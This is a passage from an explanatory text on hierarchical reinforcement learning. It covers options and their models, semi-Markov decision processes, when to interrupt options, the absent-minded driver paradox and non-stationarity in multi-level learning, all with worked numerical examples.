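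A primitive action is also an option, one that can start wherever the action is available, always selects that action, and stops after one step. An agent can therefore choose from one list that includes both a push and "push until the door opens". In the standard definition, an option's policy selects primitive actions, but Klissarov and colleagues point out that it can also select other options, which produces a hierarchy.

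### What an option is worth

To compare options, the agent needs to predict the reward that each one brings while it runs and the state in which it ends. Sutton and colleagues call these predictions the option's model. If option *o* starts in state *s* and stops after *k* steps, the reward part is

$$R_o(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k \,\right]$$

where *r*₁ is the reward from the first step, *r*₂ the reward from the second, and so on. The number of steps *k* is usually random. The other part has a value for each state *s′* in which the option might end:

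$$P_o(s' \mid s) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, \Pr(o \text{ stops in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps})$$

This combines the chance of ending in *s′* with a penalty for getting there late. Because of the penalty, the values of *P* for all end states add up to less than 1, even if the option is certain to stop eventually. *The Termination Critic* (2019), a paper on when options should end, therefore calls *P* a sub-probability distribution.

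Neither formula requires anyone to add up an endless series. After one step, the option has either stopped or is running from a new state, and its model from the new state is of the same kind. Each part of the model can therefore be written in terms of itself:

$$R_o(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\,(1-\beta(s'))\,R_o(s') \,\right]$$

$$P_o(x \mid s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\, \beta(s')\,\mathbf{1}[s'=x] + (1-\beta(s'))\,P_o(x \mid s') \,\right]$$

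Here *r* and *s′* are the reward and the new state after the first step, and **1**[*s′* = *x*] is 1 if the new state is *x* and 0 otherwise.

These formulas settle the case of the stiff door. Suppose each push opens it with probability 0.5. As before, every step brings a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.9 and being in the next room is worth 10. The option "push until the door opens" may start in front of the shut door, always pushes, and stops in the next room. Write *R* for its reward term. The first push brings −1, and with probability 0.5 the agent is still in front of the door one step later, with the same prospects as at the start:

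$$R = -1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times R \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = \frac{-1}{0.55} \approx -1.82$$

For the discounted probability of arriving, *P*, the first push either succeeds or leaves the agent where it was:

$$P = 0.9 \times (0.5 + 0.5P) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.818$$

The door is certain to open eventually, so 0.818 is less than 1 only because of the delay. The option's value is −1.82 + 0.818 × 10 ≈ 6.36.

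The detour takes exactly two steps. Its reward term is −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 and its discounted arrival probability is 0.9² = 0.81. The detour is therefore worth −1.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, and the agent should push.

Pushing also takes two steps on average, so without discounting the two options would tie at 8 each. With discounting, pushing is worth more, because arriving a step early gains more than arriving a step late loses. Arriving after one step instead of two raises the factor multiplying the room's value from 0.81 to 0.9, a gain of 0.09, while arriving after three steps lowers it to 0.729, a loss of 0.081. An agent that knew only the average duration of each option could not detect this difference.

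An agent with the two numbers −1.82 and 0.818 needs no other information about pushing. It would make the same choice if a motor opened the door or someone picked the lock, as long as the numbers were the same. It can also reuse the numbers when its goals change. If the next room turned out to be worth 20, pushing would be worth about 14.5 and the detour 14.3, which the agent could work out without thinking about the door again.

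This shows when one kind of agent can ignore realisations. A run of two pushes and a run of five are different realisations with different rewards, and the model averages over them, weighting each by its probability given the policy and the door. What happens afterwards depends only on the end state, because the environment is an MDP. But the two numbers are enough only if the agent maximises expected reward with the model's discount factor. Someone whose meeting starts in two steps would want to know that the door has a 25 per cent chance of still being shut by then, which the two numbers don't show. Including the deadline would require making time part of the state, so that arriving on time and arriving late were different end states.

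### Choosing among options

An agent that chooses among options faces a *semi-Markov decision process* (SMDP) rather than an MDP, because its choices last for varying numbers of steps. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) uses a version in which each choice in each state has a joint probability distribution over the next state and the number of steps taken to reach it. The distribution has to be joint because the duration and the destination may depend on each other. For example, if a robot told to leave a room has one exit nearby and another far away, a quick departure is evidence that it used the near one.

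Sutton and colleagues prove that an MDP with a fixed set of options is an SMDP if the agent chooses only among those options and lets each one run until it stops. The proof requires that an option not depend on anything that happened before it started. The state in which the option starts then determines the probabilities of everything that happens until it stops. Suppose an option pushes a door until it opens, but gives up after one push if the agent has already failed at that door today. This option breaks the rule because its consequences depend on the earlier failure as well as on the state in which it starts. They could be predicted from the state alone only if the state included whether the agent had already failed.

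The value of a state is now the value of the best option available there:

$$V(s) = \max_{o} \Big[\, R_o(s) + \sum_{s'} P_o(s' \mid s)\, V(s') \,\Big]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the SMDP, named after Richard Bellman, who established the corresponding equation for MDPs. It has the same form as the formula for the value of a state in an MDP, except that it has no separate discount factor, because *P* already includes it, raised to the power the option's duration requires. In front of the door, the value is the larger of 6.36 and 6.2, which is 6.36.

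A still higher level can treat this whole choice as one action. Suppose a level-2 policy pushes the door open and then crosses the room to a chair, which takes three steps at −1 each. Crossing has a reward term of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 and a discounted arrival probability of 0.9³ = 0.729. Since the crossing starts only once the door is open, both figures are multiplied by 0.818, the discounted arrival probability for opening the door. The level-2 policy has a reward term of −1.82 + 0.818 × (−2.71) ≈ −4.04 and a discounted arrival probability of 0.818 × 0.729 ≈ 0.596. A level-3 policy can use these two figures without considering the door.

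Bui and colleagues describe the general method as "lifting" the model, which means keeping only the moments when a level-*k* policy ends and treating the level-*k* policies as primitive actions. They trace the idea to Forestier and Varaiya, who studied two layers of control in 1978 and showed that the states at those moments form a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present one. What counts as a primitive action therefore depends partly on which level of the hierarchy one chooses to model.

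If the models are correct, a plan over a given set of options will on average achieve exactly its predicted value, though the best such plan may be worse than the best plan over primitive actions. Sutton and colleagues contrast this with methods that group similar states, where a plan may fall short of its predicted value even if the models are correct.

### What the current state leaves out

A policy is *Markov* if its choice depends only on the current state. Even when every policy in a hierarchy is Markov, the hierarchy usually doesn't behave like a Markov policy over primitive actions.

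Suppose the agent at the door tosses a coin to choose between pushing and the detour, then follows its choice to the end. At the start, it pushes with probability 0.5. After a failed push, it faces the same shut door but pushes with probability 1, because the pushing option is still running. No rule that depends only on the state can produce both probabilities. A flat policy that pushed with probability 0.5 whenever it faced the shut door would sometimes push once and then take the detour, which the hierarchical agent never does.

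In an example from Sutton and colleagues, an option for picking up an object and an option for putting it down may require different movements from the same intermediate position. Bui and colleagues make the general point that a person's next action depends on their current intermediate intentions as well as their position, so an observer who sees only the position is missing part of what determines the action.

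In some hierarchies, the state alone is enough to tell which task is under way. Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares, which has to fetch a passenger from one of four places and deliver them to one of four. "Get the passenger" and "deliver the passenger" both use a navigation subroutine. The state includes whether the passenger is in the taxi, so the taxi needs no separate record of which task it is doing.

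Where the state doesn't reveal the running option, one can add it. *SOAC* (2020), a paper on learning options, writes out the rule. Let *z* be the option that was running a moment ago, *s* the state the agent has just reached, and μ the higher-level policy. The probability that the option *z′* runs next is

$$\Pr(z' \mid s, z) = \big(1-\beta_z(s)\big)\,\mathbf{1}[z'=z] + \beta_z(s)\,\mu(z' \mid s)$$

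The old option either continues or stops, and if it stops, the higher level picks again. The next primitive action then depends only on *s* and *z′*. In front of the shut door, the pushing option has a stopping probability of 0, so it is certain to continue, which could not be predicted from the state alone.

With more levels, one has to record which policy is running at each level. Dietterich uses a stack, as programming languages do. When a subroutine starts, its name goes on top of the stack, and when it ends, its name comes off. The state of the world and the contents of the stack together determine the next primitive action. If an option has a time limit, one also has to record how long it has been running.

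### The flattening objection

One objection to this repair is that the levels seem to be only a way of describing the agent's behaviour. If the state and the stack determine what the agent does next, a table can list the resulting action, or its probabilities, for every combination of the two. That table is a flat policy that produces exactly the same behaviour as the hierarchy.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell study hierarchies of "machines", small programs that can carry out an action, call another machine, hand control back or leave a choice for the agent to make. They prove that pairing every machine state with every state of the environment gives an ordinary MDP, whose best policy selects the same primitive actions as the best policy the machines allow.

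The case against hierarchy is even stronger for an agent whose only goal is reward, because it can do without the stack too. In a fully observed MDP, some optimal policy depends only on the state and selects only primitive actions, so options never raise the highest value an agent could reach. In the door example, the flat rule "push whenever the door is shut" has a value of 6.36, the same as the option.

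Restricting an agent to options can even lower that value. In an experiment by Sutton and colleagues, an agent moves around four connected rooms and has options that take it to the doorways. If the goal is in the middle of a room, an agent with only these options reaches it only if it happens to cross it on the way to a doorway. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a stuck door that needs an unusual combination of pushing and jiggling. A robot with a fixed door-opening skill may fail to open it, even though a policy over individual movements could have succeeded.

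One reply to the objection is that the table still contains the hierarchy, because one of its columns lists the running options. Deleting that column would change the coin-tossing agent's behaviour, so the table keeps the levels under another name. This reply is only partly right, because the agent needs some memory but not necessarily a memory of options. At the door, a single bit recording whether the agent had already pushed would work equally well. We therefore can't tell from behaviour alone which hierarchy produced it, or whether any did. Bui and colleagues can infer what a person is doing at each level because they give their system the library of possible policies beforehand.

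Nesting policies adds no new behaviour, but it can reduce how much an agent has to store and revise. The taxi problem has 500 states, one for each combination of 25 taxi squares, five passenger locations (the four places and the taxi itself) and four destinations. A flat policy needs an entry for every state. But the route to a given place depends only on the taxi's square and the place it is heading for, which makes 100 combinations, whether or not a passenger is on board. Fetching and delivering can therefore share a navigation subroutine, and if roadworks close a street, the agent has to revise its routes only once. In a flat table, it would have to make the same change in many rows. Parr and Russell's construction also loses this sharing, because it requires a separate copy of a machine for each point in the hierarchy that calls it.

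The hierarchy produces this saving largely because each subroutine can ignore the parts of the state that are irrelevant to it. Dietterich found that his method learned much faster than ordinary flat learning when its subroutines did this. Without it, his method did about as well as Parr and Russell's learning method, or worse.

### Computation and search

Parr and Russell also show how a hierarchy reduces the work of finding a good policy. In most rows of their combined table, the machine permits only one action. Removing those rows leaves an SMDP that contains only the points where a choice is open and has the same best policy. They tested this on a maze of about 3,600 states. The top machine picked a compass direction, the machines below it moved along a hallway and chose how to deal with each obstacle, and the lowest machines carried out the individual moves.

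| | Without the machines | With the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Time to solve the maze when its layout is known | 4,544 seconds | 185 seconds, plus 866 to build the smaller problem |
| Steps of experience needed to learn a policy of the same quality | 9,000,000 | 270,000 |

The comparison of solving times slightly favours the machines, because the longer time is for finding the best policy overall, while the shorter one is for finding only the best policy that the machines allow. Parr and Russell also acknowledge that the speed reflects knowledge they put into the machines. For example, a programmer who knows that a maze consists of hallways can build that into the machines, which leaves less of the problem to solve.

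The four-room experiment shows a similar saving more clearly. Sutton and colleagues planned by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly, starting with a value of zero for every state except the goal. With primitive actions, correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round. With the doorway options and a goal in a doorway, correct values covered the adjoining rooms after one round and the whole building after two. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent also needed primitive actions, and the values spread slowly until they reached the first doorway, then room by room.

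Extra options can also slow planning. Sutton and colleagues cite a result by Hauskrecht and others that this may happen if the initial value estimates are too optimistic. They also mention older research in which planners with too many ready-made action sequences spent too long considering them. Klissarov and colleagues warn that if the agent has to discover its options first, the discovery may take more experience and computation than solving the task directly.

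It is harder to say why hierarchies help agents that learn from experience. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the supposed benefits separately on simulated tasks that involved walking, navigating and handling objects. They attributed most of the advantage to better exploration. An agent that commits to a course of action for a while gets further from its starting point than one that chooses again at every step, so it encounters more that it can learn from. Flat agents performed about as well as hierarchical ones when given exploration methods inspired by hierarchy. That supports the flattening objection, since the benefit didn't depend on having levels in the finished policy.

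Exploration can't be the whole explanation, however. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and so never explore. On one maze task, a hierarchical method reached the goal in 90 per cent of attempts, compared with 16 per cent for a flat one. Part of the reason is that discounting makes it very hard to tell good primitive actions from bad ones when the goal is far away. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.99, wasting one step reduces the return by about 0.009 if the goal is ten steps away, but by less than 0.0001 if it is 500 steps away. Errors in the agent's value estimates can easily be larger than that. A lower-level policy avoids this problem by aiming at a nearby subgoal.

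Zhou and Kao first used subgoals only to improve a flat agent's estimates of how good each action was, which raised its success rate to 55 per cent. They found another cause in the recordings, which contain many examples of reaching a nearby place efficiently and few of reaching a distant one. So they trained one policy on nearby goals alone, then trained a flat policy for distant goals to imitate what the short-range policy would do to reach useful subgoals along the way. Across 20 sets of recordings, the flat policy matched or beat the existing methods, including the hierarchical ones.

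This result gives both sides of the flattening dispute some support. The finished agent has no levels and performs no worse without them, as the objection predicts. But it learned its behaviour from a policy for shorter tasks, and the flat method that learned without one did far worse.

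## When to keep to a chosen policy and when to interrupt it

An agent that runs every option to its end may continue with one that no longer makes sense. Suppose the stiff door can also jam. Each push now opens it with probability 0.5, jams it for good with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing. The option "push until the door opens" ends only in the next room, so if the door jams, the agent will push it for ever. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, pushing for ever is worth −10, while the detour, still available from the same spot, is worth 6.2.

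The risk of a jam lowers the value of pushing from the start. If the agent never gives up, the value *V* of pushing satisfies

$$V = -1 + 0.9\,\big(0.5 \times 10 + 0.4\,V + 0.1 \times (-10)\big) \quad\Rightarrow\quad V \approx 4.06$$

If the agent takes the detour as soon as the door jams, 6.2 replaces −10 in this formula and pushing is worth about 6.34.

### The interruption theorem

Sutton and colleagues start with a higher-level policy μ that chooses among options and lets each one finish. *Q*(*s*, *o*) is the value of running option *o* from state *s* until it stops and then following μ, and *V*(*s*) is the value of letting μ choose afresh in *s*. They prove that interrupting *o* in any state where *Q*(*s*, *o*) is less than *V*(*s*) never lowers the expected return, where the return is the total discounted reward.

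1. What an option does next depends only on the present state, so an option that has been running for some time is worth *Q*(*s*, *o*), just as if it had started in *s*.
2. Until the first interruption, an agent that follows the new rule acts exactly like one that doesn't, and collects the same reward on average.
3. At the interruption, carrying on would be worth *Q*(*s*, *o*). Choosing afresh, and never interrupting again, is worth *V*(*s*), which is more.
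4. Interrupting one option and then returning to the old way of acting is therefore at least as good as never interrupting, whatever the starting state.
5. The same holds for the next option and for every one after it. Making them all interruptible, one at a time, never lowers the value at any stage, and in the limit the agent follows the new rule throughout.

The value of every state is then at least as high as before, and it is higher for any state from which the agent could reach one where it would interrupt. For options that keep track of time, such as one that gives up after twenty pushes, the proof replaces the state with the full history since the option started.

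The argument relies on three assumptions. The state must contain everything relevant to the future, or the first step fails. The values must be accurate enough to show which of the two is larger. And comparing them must take no time or effort. In practice it takes both, which is one reason philosophers think people should resist reconsidering their intentions.

Interruption can help even when nothing unexpected happens. In one of two examples from Sutton and colleagues, an agent crosses an open area using seven options, each of which heads straight for a particular landmark. The best plan that follows every option to its landmark takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turns towards the next landmark before it reaches the current one. This cuts corners and shortens the journey to 474 steps. The best possible route takes 425 steps, but the agent can't follow it exactly because it is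 always heading for one of the landmarks.

In the other example, the agent moves a weight along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the weight to rest at position 1. Another brings it to rest at position 2 but can start only beyond position 0.5. An agent that lets each option finish has to brake almost to a stop halfway and needs over 200 steps, while an agent that can interrupt options needs 121.

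The improvement requires little extra computation, because an agent that has planned with options already has the values it needs to compare. The agent could even choose again at every step, so that no option ran for more than one step. The options would still be useful, because planning with them may be much faster than planning with primitive actions.

### Two losses from letting subtasks finish

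In this proof, an interrupted option is a new option with an earlier stopping rule. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a stopping rule has two separate functions. It defines the task, by setting the period over which rewards count and the reward on leaving, and it determines when the higher level may choose again. They call the end of the task "termination" and the return of control to the higher level "interruption".

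The robot that docks with its charger learns to dock by being judged when the docking task terminates. A higher level might check every second whether docking is still worthwhile. Those checks change how long the robot keeps trying to dock, but not what counts as success. If the task instead terminated at each check, the robot would be judged every second and would be learning a different task.

To keep the two apart, Liu and Jing define values with two labels, one for the level that has control and another for the task whose reward they are measuring. Each time step then has four stages:

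- The level in control chooses a subtask, which may choose a further subtask, and so on down to a primitive action.
- The environment changes, and every task that is under way receives its own reward.
- Some tasks may terminate. If several do so at once, the highest one determines the exit rewards, and everything below it ends as well.
- The interruption rule determines which level has control at the next step.

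Under *semi-Markov execution*, the higher level regains control only when a subtask terminates, whereas under *Markov execution* it chooses again at every step. Klissarov and colleagues describe a range between these extremes, in which the agent checks every *k* steps. If *k* is greater than 1, what may happen next depends on the time left until the next check, as well as on the state and the running option.

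An agent may choose badly if it plans to finish every option but is free to interrupt them, or the reverse. At the door that can jam, an agent that expects to finish its options values pushing at 4.06 and the detour at 6.2, so it takes the detour. Being free to interrupt doesn't help it then, since nothing goes wrong on the detour. An agent that expects to be able to give up on pushing values pushing at 6.34, so it pushes. The first agent's choice is worth 0.14 less, because it calculated its values as if it couldn't interrupt.

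Liu and Jing compare four returns, which they label A to D:

| | Subtasks run until they terminate | The agent chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Best higher-level policy if subtasks run to the end | C | B |
| Best higher-level policy if the agent chooses at every step | D | A |

The total loss from planning for and using semi-Markov execution is

$$A - C = (A - B) + (B - C)$$

The *execution loss*, *B* − *C*, comes from letting subtasks finish when the agent could have chosen again. The *policy loss*, *A* − *B*, comes from having planned on the assumption that they would finish. At the door, *A* is 6.34, *B* and *C* are both 6.2 and *D* is 4.06, so all of the loss is policy loss. According to Liu and Jing, Sutton and colleagues identified only the execution loss.

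In one example, an agent walks round a rectangular block to reach a goal on the far side. Each step gives a reward of −1, without discounting. The left route is 12 steps long and the right route is 14. Each time the agent steps onto the first corner on the left, it has a 50% chance of being carried two squares further on. At the first corner on the right, it has a 50% chance of being carried the whole length of the corridor. The higher level always picks a subgoal five steps away, and the lower level takes the shortest path to it.

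- *C* is −12. An agent that has to reach each subgoal gains nothing from being carried forward, because it lands beyond its subgoal and walks back. It therefore takes the shorter route, on the left.
- *B* is −11. The agent has the same policy but picks a new subgoal at every step. If the left corner carries it forward, it keeps going and arrives after 10 steps instead of 12.
- *A* is −8. An agent that planned to choose at every step goes right. If the corner doesn't carry it, it steps off and back on to get another chance, which takes two steps. It needs one such retry on average, so the journey takes 1 + 2 + 5 steps.
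- *D* is −14. An agent that goes right but has to finish each subgoal walks back whenever the corner carries it forward, so it takes the full 14 steps either way.

The execution loss is 1 and the policy loss is 3. Adding interruption to a finished plan therefore recovers only a quarter of what the agent could gain.

*A* is at least as high as *B*, and *C* is at least as high as *D*, because *A* and *C* are by definition the best returns for their kind of execution. It takes a proof to show that *B* is at least as high as *C*. With two levels, the reasoning resembles that of the interruption theorem. An optimal higher-level policy always picks the most valuable option, so a new choice is never worse than the option already running. With a poor policy, an agent that chooses again at every step may drop a good option for a bad one. The rule of Sutton and colleagues avoids this by interrupting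 only when the new choice is worth more.

With more levels, Liu and Jing need a *compatibility condition*, under which any subtask available to a task below the top one must also be directly available to the top task. Suppose a passenger can only tell a taxi driver to go to the airport, and the driver picks the motorway. Halfway there, fares rise and a longer route becomes more profitable for the driver. The passenger arrives on time if the driver has to finish what he started, but if the passenger has to repeat the instruction at every junction, the driver switches to the longer route. The condition fails because the passenger can't choose the motorway directly, so each new instruction lets the driver, whose interests differ, choose the route again. Liu and Jing give a counterexample of this kind for hierarchies with several levels.

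### How large the losses are in practice

Liu and Jing measured both losses in a version of the four-room building with some moves made random. In "slip" environments, the agent sometimes landed on a random neighbouring square instead of the one it had chosen. In "teleport" environments, it sometimes landed on a random square anywhere in the building. They trained agents with Option-Critic, an existing algorithm that learns options and the choice among them together, using four or eight options and three levels of randomness. They then ran the same trained agents under both kinds of execution. They also tested agents that had let options finish while gathering experience but had learned higher-level values suited to choosing at every step.

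When the chance of a random event was one in three, the average numbers of steps to the goal were as follows.

| Environment | Options run to the end | Same agents, choosing at every step | Agents trained for choosing at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip, 4 options | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slip, 8 options | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Teleport, 4 options | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Teleport, 8 options | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

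The order was the same in all twelve combinations of environment, number of options and level of randomness. But the figures vary a great deal between trained agents. The 41.8 in the first row has a standard deviation of 35.1 across ten policies, so a few bad ones may account for much of the difference. The theory also concerns optimal policies, whereas these agents had trained for a limited time, so some of the improvement in the last column may come from better learning rather than from removing the policy loss.

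Choosing at every step throughout training worked less well in the two eight-option settings that Liu and Jing discuss in their main text. They explain that this cuts subtasks off before they reach their own rewards, and that the agent loses the persistence that helps it explore. Klissarov and colleagues also warn that an agent that can interrupt its options while still learning them may learn to end every one after a single step.

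Liu and Jing took simulated robots that had already learned to pursue subgoals and changed only how they carried out what they had learned. A four-legged robot's success rate rose from 49.1 to 72.1 per cent in a randomised version of a navigation task, but only from 91.7 to 94.0 per cent in the ordinary version. This fits the idea that commitment is most harmful when the world is unpredictable. In two other tasks the rate rose by about 2 and 3 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs.

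The benefit was less clear for a simulated running robot. Each of 50 training runs split into two branches, one that kept its learned stopping rules and one that chose at every step. With two options, the average return was 2,257 with the stopping rules and 2,269 without them. With eight options, the averages were 2,111 and 2,268. The standard deviations were above 500, so the gain with two options is negligible and the gain with eight is uncertain.

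### Subtasks judged by their own rewards

An agent can also lose reward because a subtask has the wrong goal, no matter how often the higher level chooses again. Suppose a robot has to get from a room to a store, and its first subtask is to leave the room as fast as possible. The near exit is 2 steps from the robot and 5 from the store. The far exit is 3 steps from the robot and 1 from the store. The robot follows the subtask and leaves by the near exit, so the journey takes 7 steps instead of 4.

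Dietterich distinguishes two standards of optimality. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward that the hierarchy allows. The hierarchy here allows either exit, so the hierarchically optimal policy takes 4 steps. A policy is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy maximizes that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. The recursively optimal policy here leaves by the near exit and takes 7 steps.

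Parr and Russell's machines lead to hierarchical optimality because their method makes all the open choices together, based on how those choices affect the total reward. Dietterich's MAXQ method, which learns a separate value function for each subtask, aims for recursive optimality. A recursively optimal policy may get less reward, but the robot can learn one way of leaving the room and use it on every errand. Under hierarchical optimality, the best exit depends on where the robot is going next, so the robot may need a different exit policy for each destination.

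If "leave the room as fast as possible" is the only available choice, the robot will choose it every time, so choosing again at every step doesn't help. Letting the higher level take single steps as well helps. If the exits are on opposite sides, one step towards the far exit leaves the robot 2 steps from that exit and 3 from the other. The subtask then leads it out by the far exit, and the journey takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.

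A designer can also change the subtask's reward. Dietterich allows an extra reward or penalty for each state in which a subtask may end. With a penalty of 5 at the near exit and 1 at the far one, the totals are 7 and 4, so the subtask uses the far exit. Liu and Jing include such exit rewards in their definition of a task. The subtask takes account of what comes afterwards if the exit reward equals the higher level's value for the state in which the subtask ends, and ignores it if the exit reward is zero. But exit rewards that suit one errand may not suit another.

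### A driver who can't tell two exits apart

The interruption theorem also fails if the agent can't tell which state it is in. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home on a motorway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

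Suppose first that the driver can't randomise. He must do the same thing at both exits, so he gets 0 if he plans to leave and 1 if he plans to drive on. He decides to drive on. When he comes to an exit, he reasons that under this plan he is equally likely to be at either one. Leaving now would give him 0 or 4, which is 2 on average, so it seems better than driving on. But he reasons the same way at the first exit, so he leaves there and gets 0 instead of the 1 he would have got by keeping to his plan.

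An exit counter on the dashboard would prevent this. At the first exit, he would compare 0 for leaving with at least 1 for driving on, and drive on. At the second, he would compare 4 for leaving with 1 for driving on, and leave. Interrupting his plan would then raise the return from 1 to 4, consistent with the theorem. Without the counter, his estimate of 2 depends on the probability that he is at the second exit, which comes from the plan he is about to give up. In an MDP, by contrast, the value of switching in a state doesn't depend on how often the agent gets there.

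The problem remains if he can randomise. Let *p* be the probability that he drives on at each exit. At the bar, the plan is worth

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The random plan beats both fixed ones because it gives him some chance of passing the first exit and taking the second. Piccione and Rubinstein show that randomising can be strictly better than every fixed plan only if the decision-maker may face the same choice twice without knowing it.

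Suppose he now reaches an exit with this plan in mind. He always reaches the first exit, and reaches the second two times in three, so he gives probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 to being at the first. If he could adopt a new *p* for this exit and any later one, its value would be

$$0.6\,(4p - 3p^2) + 0.4\,\big(4(1-p) + p\big)$$

His expected payoff is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to 2/3. So he seems to have a reason to change his plan, although nothing unexpected has happened. Yet at the bar, a plan with *p* = 1/3 is worth only 1.

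Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), deny that there is any inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein set out the argument for this view in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their survey of the replies to their own paper. When the driver is at one exit, he controls only what he does there, and he knows he will reason the same way at both exits. He should therefore take his behaviour at the other exit as fixed and decide only what to do now.

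If he will drive on with probability *p* = 2/3 at the other exit, leaving now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If this is the first exit, driving on is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, because he will leave at the second with probability 1/3. If this is the second exit, driving on is worth 1. Overall, driving on is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, the same as leaving, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. If *p* were lower, driving on now would be better, and if it were higher, leaving would be better, so 2/3 is the only stable value.

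Piccione and Rubinstein accept these assumptions as plausible but not as compulsory. They ask why the driver should treat a change of action as a single exception when he will face identical circumstances later. They also stress the version without randomising, where the reply gives no stable answer, because he should leave if he expects to drive on at the other exit and drive on if he expects to leave there.

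The disagreement depends partly on what a change of mind would alter. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a program that sets what the driver does at each exit, but which he can replace with one that drives on with a different probability from then on. He would then control his later behaviour. But if he always replaces the program when he can, he does so at the first exit. The probability of 0.6 that he is at the first exit is then wrong, and changing his probability of driving on from 2/3 to 1/3 lowers his average return from 4/3 to 1. The apparent gain from 1.6 to 1.8 requires him to have kept to his plan at the first exit and to abandon it only now.

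The driver also values his unchanged plan at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein report Grove and Halpern's observation that before setting out he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the journey, but at the first exit he would refuse it. The value is higher on the road because he averages over the exits he might be at, which counts a journey twice if it reaches both exits, and no such journey ends in the dangerous area. Aumann, Hart and Perry confirm in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) that probabilities may change in such cases without new information. The rise in the plan's apparent value is therefore not evidence that the driver has learned something that should affect his choice.

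The same problem can arise without forgetfulness. A robot whose sensors can't tell two junctions apart would face it, and so might an organisation that has to give the same instruction to staff in different situations. Piccione and Rubinstein credit the organisational interpretation to Isbell. In all these cases, one should judge a rule for interrupting by what happens if the agent follows it everywhere it applies.

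### Mistaken values and fixed sequences

An agent that knows exactly where it is may still have wrong values. Suppose a robot stands midway between two exits, five steps from each, and either will do. It takes a step to the left, leaving the left exit four steps away and the right one six. With correct values it would keep going. But if it overestimates the distance to the left exit and underestimates the distance to the right one, each by more than one step, the right exit seems nearer and it turns back. If its estimates in the middle favour the left exit, it will go back and forth forever. A robot that picked either exit and kept to it would reach it in five steps.

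The interruption theorem doesn't require the agent to interrupt whenever doing so would help, so an agent with imperfect estimates can be more cautious. If every estimate is within some margin *e* of the correct value, the agent can choose to interrupt only when a new choice looks better than continuing by more than 2*e*. Each interruption is then a real improvement, so the guarantee still holds. The agent will miss some worthwhile switches, and more of them if its estimates are less accurate.

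People seem to carry out some sequences of actions without reconsidering partway through. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, had people make two choices in each round of a task. The first choice usually led to one of two situations and occasionally to the other. In either situation, people chose again between the same two actions and might win a reward. If they reconsidered after the first choice, their second would depend on the situation they had reached.

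After a rewarded round, people who repeated their first action also tended to repeat the second, even when they had reached a different situation from the one in the previous round. They also responded faster when they completed a sequence this way. Models in which people choose between single actions and whole sequences fitted the results better than models in which habits are separate single actions. Dezfouli and Balleine acknowledge that this doesn't rule out every model of habits as single actions.

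Such a sequence is less flexible than most options, because the second action doesn't depend on what happens after the first. It would often have been appropriate in this experiment, since the first action usually led to the same situation as before. We therefore can't tell from the results whether people would be as slow to reconsider if surprises were common or mistakes had serious consequences. The faster responses suggest that people need time to reconsider, which the interruption theorem leaves out.

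## Learning several levels at once

So far, the option "push until the door opens" has had a fixed chance of success. An agent that is still learning to push gets better at it. The option keeps its name on the higher level's list, but its consequences change. If each push opens the door with probability *p*, and the rewards are as before, the option is worth

$$V(p) = \frac{9p - 1}{0.1 + 0.9p}$$

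At *p* = 0.4, pushing is worth 5.65, so the agent should take the detour, which is worth 6.2. Pushing is better at *p* = 0.5, where it is worth 6.36, and at 0.8, where it is worth 7.56. The best choice changes at about *p* = 0.47.

The result of a higher-level action now depends on the lower level's current skill as well as on the current state. Researchers call this problem *non-stationarity*, and it makes old experience misleading. Suppose three quarters of the agent's recorded attempts at the door date from when *p* was 0.4, and the rest from when it was 0.8. Their average return is 6.13, so the agent still prefers the detour, although pushing is now worth 7.56.

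The agent may also never get that far. If it takes the detour whenever pushing looks worse, it doesn't practice pushing, so the opening probability stays at 0.4 and the detour remains the right choice.

Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, point out that the lower level changes both because its policy improves and because it has to try out variations to learn, for example by adding random noise to its movements. The same instruction can therefore have different results even when the underlying policy hasn't changed. Training the levels one at a time from the bottom up avoids the problem but is slow.

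### Treating the state reached as the state chosen

Levy and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Actor-Critic, trains all the levels together. Every level except the lowest acts by choosing a *subgoal*, a state for the level below to reach.

1. The top level takes in the current state and the goal of the task, and chooses a subgoal.
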